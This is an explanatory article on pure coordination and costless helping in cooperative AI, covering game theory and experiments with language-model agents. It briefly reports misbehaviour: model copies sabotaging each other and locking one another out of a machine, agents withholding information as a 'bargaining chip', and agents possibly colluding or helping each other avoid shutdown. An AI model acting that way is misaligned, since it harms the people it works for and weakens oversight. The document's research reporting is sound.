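# Pure coordination and costless helping in cooperative AI

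## Games in which no one's interests conflict

Pure coordination and costless helping are two kinds of cooperation problem in which nobody profits when cooperation fails. In pure coordination, several solutions are equally good and the participants only have to settle on the same one. In costless helping, one participant can do another a favour at no cost to itself. Both belong to cooperative AI, a field that Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed for research on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Research on cooperation often starts from temptation, where a participant does better by letting the others down. Groups also fail when there is no temptation at all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the ways in which groups of AI agents go wrong, uses the word "miscoordination" for agents that have a clear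 common objective and still cannot align their behaviour to reach it. (An agent is an AI system that acts on its own toward a goal, for instance a language model that edits files and runs programs.)

In *CooperBench*, an example from software development, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a pair of coding agents a different feature to add to the same program. In one task, an agent had to make images mutable in the code that converts them for storage, while its partner had to add a backup function to the same code. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program, saw only its own assignment, and could message its partner. The researchers then tried to merge the two sets of changes. Both agents failed if the merge failed; otherwise, the researchers ran the tests for both features on the combined program.

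Neither agent could gain from the other's failure. The researchers had also written a joint solution that passed every test, which showed that both agents could succeed. But in 77.3% of the tasks, their reference solutions to the individual features conflicted with each other, so both agents could do their halves well and the halves might still not fit together.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

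In mathematics, a game is a situation in which each participant's outcome depends on everyone's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game by its players, the actions open to each of them, and a function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. This number, called the player's payoff, measures how well the outcome serves the player's goals, which may or may not be selfish. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

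Games differ in how far the players' payoffs rise and fall together. In a common-interest game, all players rank the outcomes in the same order. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, whatever one player gains the other loses. In mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Pure conflict is uncommon. Dafoe and colleagues point out that adding a third player will usually give some pair a chance to gain together. Even with only two players, the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games with two options each contain some common interest.

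In matching pennies, a simple zero-sum game, two players each show a coin. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose, so in the only equilibrium both players choose at random with equal odds. Equilibrium play in zero-sum games secures a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong chess program without knowing who its opponent will be. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* contrasts this with common-interest games, which often have a vast number of incompatible solutions.

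### The matching game

Ann and Bob each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. In each cell the first number is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A pure coordination game is a common-interest game with several equally good solutions, in which the players' only difficulty is picking compatible actions. Two drivers who meet on a road without traffic rules face this problem, as do two programmers who must use the same name for a shared data field.

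If Bob chooses left, Ann gets 1 by choosing left and 0 by choosing right, and the same holds for Bob if Ann chooses left. So left-left is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is right-right. There is also an equilibrium in which both toss a fair coin. Either choice then earns a player 1/2 on average, so neither can do better by switching, although they choose different sides half the time.

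Ann can work out from the table only that she should match Bob's choice, and Bob only that he should match hers. If Ann aims for the left-left equilibrium and Bob for right-right, both get nothing, even though each plays their part of an equilibrium correctly. More skill or goodwill would not have helped. Ann needed to know Bob's choice, which he would gladly have told her, whereas a player of matching pennies would want to hide it.

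Some coordination problems require agents to make different choices. For example, two agents that share a list of jobs should not both start on the same one. With two players, this is the same game as one in which they must match, with the names of Bob's options swapped. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger case, in which thirty agents running on the same model started work at the same moment on a game in a shared code repository. Eighteen of them gave their branch (a separate line of work) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Any set of different names would have worked equally well.

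### The Hi-Lo game

The Hi-Lo game changes one cell. Ann and Bob still need to match, but one match is better for both.

| | Bob: high | Bob: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The answer looks obvious, and in experiments virtually everyone chooses high, but the usual assumptions of game theory don't explain why. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, assume that both players are perfectly rational and that this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. These assumptions don't imply that Ann should choose high. She should choose it if she expects Bob to. She can expect that if Bob expects her to choose high, and he can expect that only if she expects him to. This reasoning is circular, and equally sound circular reasoning supports low. If Bob chooses low, Ann gets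 1 by choosing low and 0 by choosing high, so low-low is also an equilibrium.

There is a third equilibrium, in which both players randomize. If Bob chooses high with probability *p*, Ann expects 2*p* from high and 1 − *p* from low, and these are equal at *p* = 1/3. When both players choose high a third of the time, neither can improve alone, and each averages 2/3, which is less than the 1 each would get if both chose low.

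Ann could try to justify choosing high by treating Bob's choice as a coin toss, which gives high an average payoff of 1 and low only 1/2. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, reject this argument because Bob can reason the same way. He would then choose high for certain, which contradicts the even odds Ann assumed. The argument may still describe how imperfectly rational people think. Gold and Sugden grant that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality favour high, but they find it unsatisfactory to need imperfection to explain such a transparent game.

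The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone whenever there is one. They regarded the rule as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up because of an argument by Robert Aumann about a different game, the Stag Hunt. In that game, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both chase hares, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Aumann observed that each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag whatever she intends to do, so her promise to hunt the stag gives no information about what she will do. This objection does not apply to Hi-Lo, because a player who means to choose low wants her partner to choose low as well and has no reason to announce high. The case for Harsanyi and Selten's rule is therefore stronger in Hi-Lo than in the Stag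 Hunt, though the rule still assumes what it was meant to explain.

Authors define common-interest games differently, and the Stag Hunt meets some definitions but not others. Gold and Colman count it as a common-interest game because one outcome is best for both hunters. Under a stricter definition, which requires both players to rank every outcome the same way, it is a mixed-motive game. If one player hunts hare while the other hunts stag, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0.

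Making Ann and Bob care about each other does not help either. Suppose each player values an outcome at λ times their own payoff plus (1 − λ) times the other's, where λ = 1 is complete selfishness and λ = 0 is complete altruism. The two payoffs are equal in every cell of Hi-Lo, so the weighted sum equals the original payoff for any λ. Theories of team reasoning, in which players ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", are one proposed solution.

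### Costless helping and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In costless helping only one player has a decision to make.

| Helper's choice | Helper's payoff | Other's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 0 | 1 |
| **Withhold** | 0 | 0 |

Costless helping raises another player's payoff and leaves the helper's unchanged. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gives examples from office work, such as adding missing context to a ticket or passing on information that a colleague is waiting for.

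A helper who counts only its own payoff is indifferent between helping and withholding help, so both choices are equilibria. A helper who maximizes the group total should always help, because helping yields a total of 1 and withholding yields 0. Concern for the other player does not change matching games such as Hi-Lo, but it does solve costless helping. Under the same weighting formula, helping is worth 1 − λ and withholding is worth 0, so even slight concern makes helping the better choice.

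Costless helping involves no conflict, since neither player prefers an outcome that the other would rather avoid. It is not strictly a common-interest game, however, because the helper is indifferent between the two outcomes while the other player prefers one of them. If both players try to maximize the group's total payoff, it becomes a common-interest game with a single best solution.

Suppose Ann and Bob can each help the other at no cost. Each gets 1 if the other helps and 0 otherwise. Since neither player's choice affects their own payoff, neither can gain by changing it. All four combinations of choices are therefore equilibria, and the one in which nobody helps is as stable as the one in which both do.

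If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1/2, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players help, each gets 1/2. If only one helps, the helper gets −1/2 and the other gets 1. If neither helps, each gets 0. Whatever the other player does, each gets 1/2 more by withholding help, so the only equilibrium is that both withhold, although both would prefer that both helped. People often cooperate anyway. Gold and Sugden cite a review of one-off, anonymous experiments for money in which 40 to 50 per cent typically did. In the three games without conflict, equilibrium reasoning leaves more than one answer.

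The indifference in costless helping is also fragile. If helping lowers the helper's payoff at all, the mutual version becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if it raises that payoff even slightly, a selfish player does better by helping. Real favours seldom leave the helper's payoff exactly unchanged, since even a short message takes time to write, so in many practical cases the helper is very nearly, but not exactly, indifferent.

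### What "no conflict of interest" can mean for AI agents

AI agents can be said to have no conflicting interests when they share payoffs, share instructions, or have separate tasks that can all succeed. The differences matter because agents can meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

In the strictest sense, agents have no conflict of interest when they share the same payoffs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* requires identical preferences over outcomes and warns against confusing these with symmetric ones. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win are rivals with symmetric objectives, while two agents on a team that wins or loses the prize together have the same objective. People rarely meet this standard, since even teammates who want to win the match may care who scores. Developers can come much closer with machines, because they can give several agents exactly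 the same goal. This is most likely when one person or company deploys several agents on one job, perhaps because the parts must be done at the same time or because the other agents should be able to continue if one fails. Agents with different owners can also come close. For example, two self-driving cars on the same road have far more to lose from a collision than either could gain from risky overtaking.

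Agents can also have the same instructions but different individual scores. Yadav and colleagues put ten language-model agents in an environment with 100 pieces of information, where each agent needed pieces that others held to complete its tasks. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept its copy. Every agent was told to "maximize the system's overall revenue", but each agent's individual revenue counted only the tasks it submitted, so sending information never raised it. The researchers call this the instruction-utility gap. An agent that follows the instruction should always send what others ask for, while one that maximizes its individual revenue is the indifferent helper in the table. Several models withheld information. It is not obvious in advance which objective a language model will follow, because the revenue figures are only text in its prompt, alongside the instruction.

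In the loosest sense, agents' interests don't conflict if each has its own task and all the tasks can succeed together. This was true of the coding agents studied by Khatua and colleagues: each had its own feature to deliver, and a joint solution existed. Agents can have conflicting interests even if they are copies of the same model and the same company assigns their tasks. Anthropic told three copies of a model to move one program to another programming language, but gave each a different target language, so they could not all succeed. The agents took one another's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, in some runs by locking the others out of the machine.

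### A team acting on partial information

Unlike Ann and Bob, who choose once and know the whole table, real teams act repeatedly, and each member sees only part of the situation. The standard model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2024) describes in detail in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

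At each step of the model, the world is in some state that the agents may not see directly. All agents choose an action at the same time, each relying only on its own past observations and actions. The combined actions, together with chance, move the world to a new state. Each agent then receives its own observation, and the team receives a single shared reward. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, or indefinitely with later rewards counting for less. A solution gives each agent a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for every history the agent might have experienced. The best solution is the set of policies with the highest expected total reward.

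Finding the best joint policy is very hard. If two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories of observations. This allows 2⁷ = 128 policies per agent and 16,384 pairs of policies. A fourth step raises the number of pairs to more than a billion. For four agents with four actions, five observations and histories of length ten, Amato's count of joint policies has over 23 million digits. There are better methods than checking every combination, but in the worst case the difficulty still grows doubly exponentially.

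Most of the difficulty comes from agents observing different things. If every agent can see the full state, the team can plan as a single decision-maker would. If communication is instant, costless and noiseless, the agents should share all their observations at every step, which also lets them plan as one. In practice, sharing everything is usually impractical. Researchers have also applied this framework to language models, treating the prompt as an agent's observation, its complete response as the action, and the dialogue's turn limit as the number of steps.

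A Dec-POMDP cannot represent the indifferent helper, because the group's reward is its only payoff. The matching game is a Dec-POMDP with a single step and two best solutions. A designer who computes both agents' policies together can pick either solution, and the agents will match. Two designers who solve the problem correctly but separately may pick different solutions, and their agents will then fail to match when paired.

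## How much study these problems have received

Researchers have studied failures without a conflict of interest more in some fields than in others. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, work on teams with a shared reward goes back to the 1990s. Research on cooperation among language models is much younger and mostly uses social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, although all would do better if all cooperated. In both fields, costless helping seems to have been studied less than pure coordination.

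### Citation patterns up to 2020

When Dafoe and colleagues proposed cooperative AI as a field, they used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest. They then measured attention to each kind by how often papers from different fields cited it. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent papers went to work on conflicting interests. The share was 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

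They concluded that reinforcement learning researchers had underexplored both common-interest and mixed-motive games, and they called for more work on both. One likely reason researchers have focused more on two-player zero-sum games is that these are unusually easy to solve and to measure progress on.

This is weak evidence that researchers neglected pure coordination in particular. Classifying papers by keyword is imprecise, and Dafoe and colleagues gave percentages only for conflicting-interest work, so their figures don't show how the other citations divided between common-interest and mixed-motive work. The analysis also predates teams of language-model agents.

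Their own agenda leaned toward problems with mixed motives. They wrote that cooperative AI would "point away from zero-sum games and towards social dilemmas". They called a person and a fully aligned AI system, who have purely common interests, "an edge case" among cooperation problems. Two years later, Baumann's University College London thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), described the goal as AI that can navigate social dilemmas well.

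### Shared rewards in reinforcement learning

Dafoe and colleagues recount that in 1997 Sarit Kraus urged researchers who build multi-agent systems to study mixed motives and not just pure common interest. A 2005 review of machine learning for cooperating agents, by Liviu Panait and Sean Luke, still dealt mostly with pure common interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that much work on cooperation in AI considers only agents with the same goal, and cites examples from 1996 onward. The Dec-POMDP, which has a single team reward, is part of this work. By 2020 researchers were also turning from zero-sum games to Hanabi, a card game whose players see everyone's cards except their own, and Overcooked, a video game about cooking together.

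Pure coordination is not neglected in reinforcement learning, but the work has gaps. Only a narrower line of research addresses how an agent should behave with a partner it has never met. Decades of results on shared rewards also have little bearing on costless helping, since a Dec-POMDP cannot represent an indifferent helper.

### Tests of language models

The case that these problems have been neglected is stronger for language models. Yadav and colleagues describe a fast-growing literature on cooperation among language-model agents, which deals mainly with social dilemmas, where the helper gives something up now or later. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that most studies of language models in repeated games have used the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025)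 describes a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that also tested agents in mixed-motive situations.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and included one coordination game as a baseline. The dilemmas were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a game about contributing to a public good, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, each receives that amount. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other player receives it minus $2. Two players who both name $5 therefore get $5 each, but either could get $6 by naming $4 instead.

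They then compared four ways of giving players a reason to cooperate: repeating the game, showing players each other's past behaviour, letting players hand their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts about payments. Some of this also applies to games without conflict. For example, a mediator who chooses for both Ann and Bob can pick left for both. But the threat of retaliation, which sustains cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, doesn't help players who already want to match but don't know how.

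Even tests under the heading of coordination often contain a conflict. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 38 games. Ten came under "cooperation", including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. Six came under "coordination":

| Game | Versions | The players' interests |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 2 | Both want to match, but each prefers a different option |
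| Stag hunt | 2 | Both do best by hunting the stag together, but the hare is safer |
| Matching pennies | 1 | Whatever one player wins, the other loses |
| Focal point | 1 | Both only want to pick the same option |

Only the last is a pure coordination game, so the total is one in 38. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of 24 games, also uses the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes to test coordination.

This would matter less if coordination were easy for models. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models did particularly well in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma family and worse in games that require coordination. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same contrast. But the coordination game in both cases was the battle of the sexes, in which the players prefer different outcomes, and this may partly explain the difficulty.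 These results don't show how well models would coordinate if their preferences matched.

Some tests remove the conflict. The survey describes one, LLM-Coordination, which consists of purely cooperative games. The experiments by Khatua and colleagues and by Yadav and colleagues, both from 2026, are others. The shortage is partly due to a lack of multi-agent tests in general. Tewolde and colleagues found only two benchmarks that concerned multi-agent systems among the hundreds on three popular leaderboards in April 2026. One has a model run a vending-machine business, and the other tests financial knowledge.

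### Why a funder prefers mixed motives

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, has chosen to concentrate on mixed motives. Its introductory course unit *Mixed Motive Settings* gives three reasons: most real-world interactions have mixed motives, these produce especially important and difficult problems, and commercial incentives are more likely to drive progress where agents fully share a goal. The Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) told applicants that work on fully cooperative settings was much less likely to score highly on impact. One of the areas open to them, *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, was explicitly about self-interested agents with mixed motives.

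Despite this preference, the Foundation's 2025 list of recent grants includes $150,974 for a project called "Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams", and adapting to new teammates is hard even when everyone wants the same thing.

Most interactions between people have mixed motives, but this is less clearly true of AI agents at present. The Cooperative AI Foundation itself says in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for proposals it issued with Google DeepMind and others in 2026, that a single actor runs the whole team of agents in most current cases. Agents on such teams are the most likely to share a goal. The course unit also concedes that current language models are "very accommodating" and that social dilemmas among them have not yet led to noticeable harm. Models have become less accommodating at least in the laboratory, where all six that Tewolde and colleagues tested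 defected throughout when they played the dilemmas once without any added mechanism. Even so, the Foundation's focus is mainly a bet on future systems with many owners.

The argument from difficulty is more persuasive. The Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes miscoordination from two other kinds of failure, conflict and collusion. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, such as in a market. The report calls miscoordination, which is failure among agents with the same goal, the "simplest kind". It expects these failures to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, although they may still be a risk in the near term. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, since they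 would also be better at pursuing goals that clash with other people's. Of the report's 13 case studies, five concern conflict and only one concerns miscoordination.

If that forecast is right, a charity with limited money should fund other work and wait for miscoordination to diminish over time. The forecast is more plausible for some failures than for others. Better communication helps two agents agree on a file name, but it doesn't help when an agent could send useful information and doesn't. Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between models' general capability and how well groups of them performed when agents gave up nothing by helping, though they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

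### Whether companies will solve the problem

A company that owns all the agents has a strong commercial incentive to make them work well together. If two of its agents overwrite each other's work, the company pays for the wasted computation and its customers see the broken product. It can change the agents' instructions, put one in charge, or use a single agent instead. These incentives have not yet been enough in software development, where the pairs of coding agents that Khatua and colleagues tested in 2026 still often failed.

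They are weaker when the agents belong to different companies and nobody owns the joint result. Suppose that making two companies' agents compatible costs 3 and saves each company 2. The work is worth doing because it saves 4 in total, but a company that pays for it alone loses 1, so each would prefer the other to pay. The owners therefore have a conflict of interest even though their agents do not. Two companies can negotiate a split, but this gets harder as the number of companies grows.

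Testing can also miss incompatibilities between different companies' products. For a case study in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for letting emergency vehicles pass, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described traffic scenes to both. The specialized pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the training. The researchers built the incompatibility in, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such failures are. It shows that two products can each follow their own rules correctly and fail only when they interact, which neither developer would discover by testing its product alone.

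Costless helping between companies has even less commercial support. Customers buy an assistant for what it does for them, and have little reason to pay more for one that also passes useful information to strangers' assistants. If the stranger works for a competitor, the help is no longer costless to the assistant's owner, even if sending the information takes no effort.

On the other hand, companies have a commercial reason to make their agents compatible, since an agent that works with everyone else's is more useful than one that doesn't. They have been quick to produce shared protocols such as A2A, a standard for communication between agents. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda for the 2026 call, acknowledges that such protocols are spreading rapidly but warns that they tend to put usefulness ahead of security and may lock users in. Such lock-in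 is a large-scale Hi-Lo game, in which no company gains by switching alone once everyone has adopted the worse standard. Dafoe and colleagues gave the same reason for starting research on cooperation early, before AI systems settle into poor equilibria.

Commercial incentives therefore give a charity good reason to skip coordination within one company's team, but not between companies. The 2026 call partly reflects this. The Foundation asks applicants to show a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" that commercial interests are unlikely to fix, and the research agenda excludes solutions that depend on one owner controlling every agent. It also invites work on what information to reveal to which agents to reduce miscoordination. Yet the 2025 grant guidelines cited coordination between autonomous vehicles as an application too narrow to be especially exciting, even though cars from different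 manufacturers are a clear example of agents with different owners and nearly the same interests.

### Coordination that nobody else wants

A further reason for caution is that agents could use the same skills to agree on high prices or help one another avoid being shut down. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that agents that behave well individually can drift into collusion when they interact, and that tests of single agents would miss this.

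Dafoe and colleagues took this worry seriously but expected widespread gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argued that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while the harm to outsiders is a side effect that should often be smaller. They offered this as a hypothesis, and it depends on the gains being widespread, because if only a few companies' agents coordinate well, everyone else is an outsider. The 2026 research agenda excludes projects that mainly aim to make agents better at cooperating in general, unless they have a clear safety motivation.

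## Why an agent may not help when helping is free

Payoffs alone don't determine what an indifferent helper will do. Yadav and colleagues put their ten agents in a simulated company to find out what language models do in this position when instructed to cooperate. They tested eight models from 2025 and presented the results at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### The simulated company

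All the agents in a run use the same model, and a run lasts 20 rounds. Every agent always has two tasks. A task lists four of the 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, and an agent that holds all four can submit it for $10,000. A new task then replaces it. If the pieces start out evenly divided, each agent holds ten, and the chance that those ten include all four pieces for a random task is about 1 in 18,700. Almost every early task therefore depends on another agent's help.

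A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. They take turns in random order, and on its turn an agent can make any number of requests, send any number of pieces and submit any finished tasks. It can also send a piece with a false value. The recipient then loses half the revenue from the task, and the sender loses nothing.

The group does best when each agent asks every holder for every piece it lacks, sends whatever others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it can. An agent that asks in one round has its pieces by its next turn, so it can finish two tasks every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, ten agents would complete 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204, because copies spread during the run and agents needed to ask for less. The researchers used 204 as the ceiling and ran each model five times.

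| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 79% | 108% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 65% | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 46% | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 39% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 30% | 66% | 68% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 17% | 60% | 45% |
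| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 6% | 77% | 11% |

The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because it also counts pieces that agents sent without being asked. OpenAI's o3 completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini, a smaller and generally weaker model.

### Separating unwillingness from incompetence

A team can do badly because its members don't share, don't ask for what they need, or forget to submit finished work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues had software take over one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the software requested every missing piece from every holder, and the agents only had to reply and submit. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives the results as shares of the ceiling.

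| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but asked for too little, so its output nearly tripled when software made requests for it and did not improve when software replied for it. Three OpenAI models (o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini) came close to the maximum when software replied for them but stayed below 20% when it made requests for them. The researchers concluded that these three could do the work but withheld or delayed information.

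This conclusion fits o3 better than the other two. Automatic requests left o3's output almost unchanged, at 31 tasks instead of 34, but automatic replies raised it to 194, so its replies were evidently the bottleneck.

o3-mini's results are harder to explain by unwillingness to share. It completed 103 tasks without automation but only about 35 when software made the requests. An agent that preferred not to share would have withheld in both versions. The share of requests that o3-mini answered fell from 94.6% to 76.5%, and the share of ready tasks it submitted fell from 95.4% to 60.7%. Submitting a ready task earns the agent $10,000 and takes one action, so neither selfishness nor rivalry explains leaving one unsubmitted. The agents more likely lost track of their own work among the extra messages. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests when they were automatic (65% instead of 45%),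 yet its output halved.

Small lapses in replying also add up, because a task needs all four pieces. If an agent asks others for each piece only once and has a 94.6% chance of getting it, all four arrive 80% of the time. If the chance is 76.5%, all four arrive only 34% of the time. Real agents can ask again or ask a second holder, so the true effect is smaller. The baseline rate is uncertain, since another table in the paper lists it as 70.5% for the same runs, but the fall in o3-mini's output doesn't depend on it.

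The version with automatic replies has a related weakness. It shows that agents can ask and submit when they have nothing else to do, but not that they can do so while also answering nine colleagues. A better control would send agents the same number of messages, none needing a reply, and measure whether they still submitted their finished tasks.

Yadav and colleagues also ran teams of 20 agents, in which o3-mini completed 187 tasks out of a ceiling of about 400, or 47%, compared with 50% in teams of ten. They reported a much larger drop in the share of ready tasks submitted, from 95% to 47% for o3-mini, but their figures for 20 agents equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, which is a different measure. The response rates for 20 agents are not useful either, because every model's rate is 0.85 times its rate for ten agents, and separate measurements would be unlikely to produce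 that pattern.

Agents can also fail to cooperate when cooperation is in their own interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested several open-weight models in the harmony game, where cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. None cooperated fully, which the paper attributes to limited reasoning.

### What the agents wrote about their choices

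Each agent had to explain its strategy for the turn in a response field called "private thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, bargaining, or putting one's own tasks first. They found such language in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. For the other five models the figure was 0.3% or less. One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip". Gemini-2.5-Pro agents typically planned to build goodwill by answering requests first.

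This supports the view that o3 withheld deliberately, but weakens it for o3-mini, because only 0.1% of o3-mini's entries contained such language. The search was crude, since it counted every use of the word "leverage", including as a verb. The researchers also concede that a model may write down a rationalization instead of its actual reason. For some models, the entries seem to come from different runs than the main results, since the task counts listed beside them don't match.

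Parts of the prompt may have encouraged haggling. The prompt omitted that a sender keeps its copy and used the word "transfer" for sending information. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which makes sense only if sending a piece means losing it. An attentive agent could have noticed that the pieces it sent stayed on its own list. The prompt also gave each piece a numerical value, used only to check whether a copy was genuine. The o3 agent with the bargaining chip noted that its piece had a value of 100, as if this were a price.

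Bargaining is also less irrational than a single choice makes it look. Sending a piece never directly changes the sender's revenue, but the game lasts 20 rounds, and an agent's later revenue depends on what others send it. Sending raises that later revenue if the others help only those who have helped them, though withholding might raise it if they give in to demands. An o3 agent that withheld information may therefore have been pursuing its own revenue, or even the group's, with a bad strategy. When every agent waits for the others to send first, hardly any agent gets what it needs, and each o3 agent completed about three tasks instead of the 20 it could have.

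### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the original set-up. The first added explicit steps to the prompt, telling agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it truthfully shared. The third hid public system messages, the agent's own earlier thoughts, and the board that listed every agent's revenue. The table gives the change in completed tasks.

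| Model | Explicit steps | Bonus for sharing | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |

The bonus had its largest effect on o3, whose output rose by 190.7%, from 34.4 tasks to 100, which is still only 49% of the ceiling. Agents earn a bonus of 10% of a task's revenue for each piece they send, so the senders of a task's four pieces together receive 40%. If the company had to fund the bonuses, the pieces for 100 tasks would cost it up to $400,000, against about $656,000 in extra revenue. Agents also earned the bonus for pieces that nobody had requested, which would add to the cost.

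The paper interprets the results as showing that explicit steps help models that lack competence, while payment helps models that are unwilling. The figures only partly fit this interpretation. Of the three models classed as unwilling, only o3 gained more from the bonus than from explicit steps. GPT-5-mini doubled its output when the prompt spelled out what to do, although this gave it no new reason to share. The bonus isn't a clean test of motives either, because announcing a payment for sharing also tells the agent that the designers want it to share.

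Hiding revenues tests whether the board made the agents see their work as a contest. The board listed each agent's earnings and marked the agent's own line with "YOU", much like a ranking. Without it, o3 completed 42 tasks instead of 34, with overlapping margins of error, so competition over visible revenues can't explain most of its failure. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini improved more clearly, but the change removed three things at once, so it is uncertain whether hiding the board caused their gains.

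Other evidence suggests that competitive framing also affects helping when the helper has to give something up. *The Energy Society* (2026) simulates agents that can donate energy to one another and may shut down. The agents made almost no donations in a competitive setting and many more in a cooperative one. Some gave away so much that they became inefficient or shut down.

Automatic replies were the most effective change for o3, though the researchers used them only as a diagnostic. They raised o3 to 95% of the ceiling, about twice what the bonus achieved. When all information is safe to share, a designer can put it where every agent can read it, so that no agent has to decide whether to help. This isn't possible if some of the information is confidential or if answering takes judgment.

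Developers can also train models to share information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents must choose the best of several options, but each sees only part of a table of ratings. A program calculates the probability that each teammate should assign to the correct option before and after a message. If a message raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, each gains one bit of information, and the sender receives a reward based on two bits. Agents get no reward for repeating what everyone knows, and they are penalized for inventing a rating. They are also rewarded for requests whose answers would be informative. Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way, and all three improved on seven collaboration tasks that they had not trained on. Unlike the flat bonus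 of $1,000, this reward depends on how useful the information is to those who receive it.

### Newer models at the break-even point

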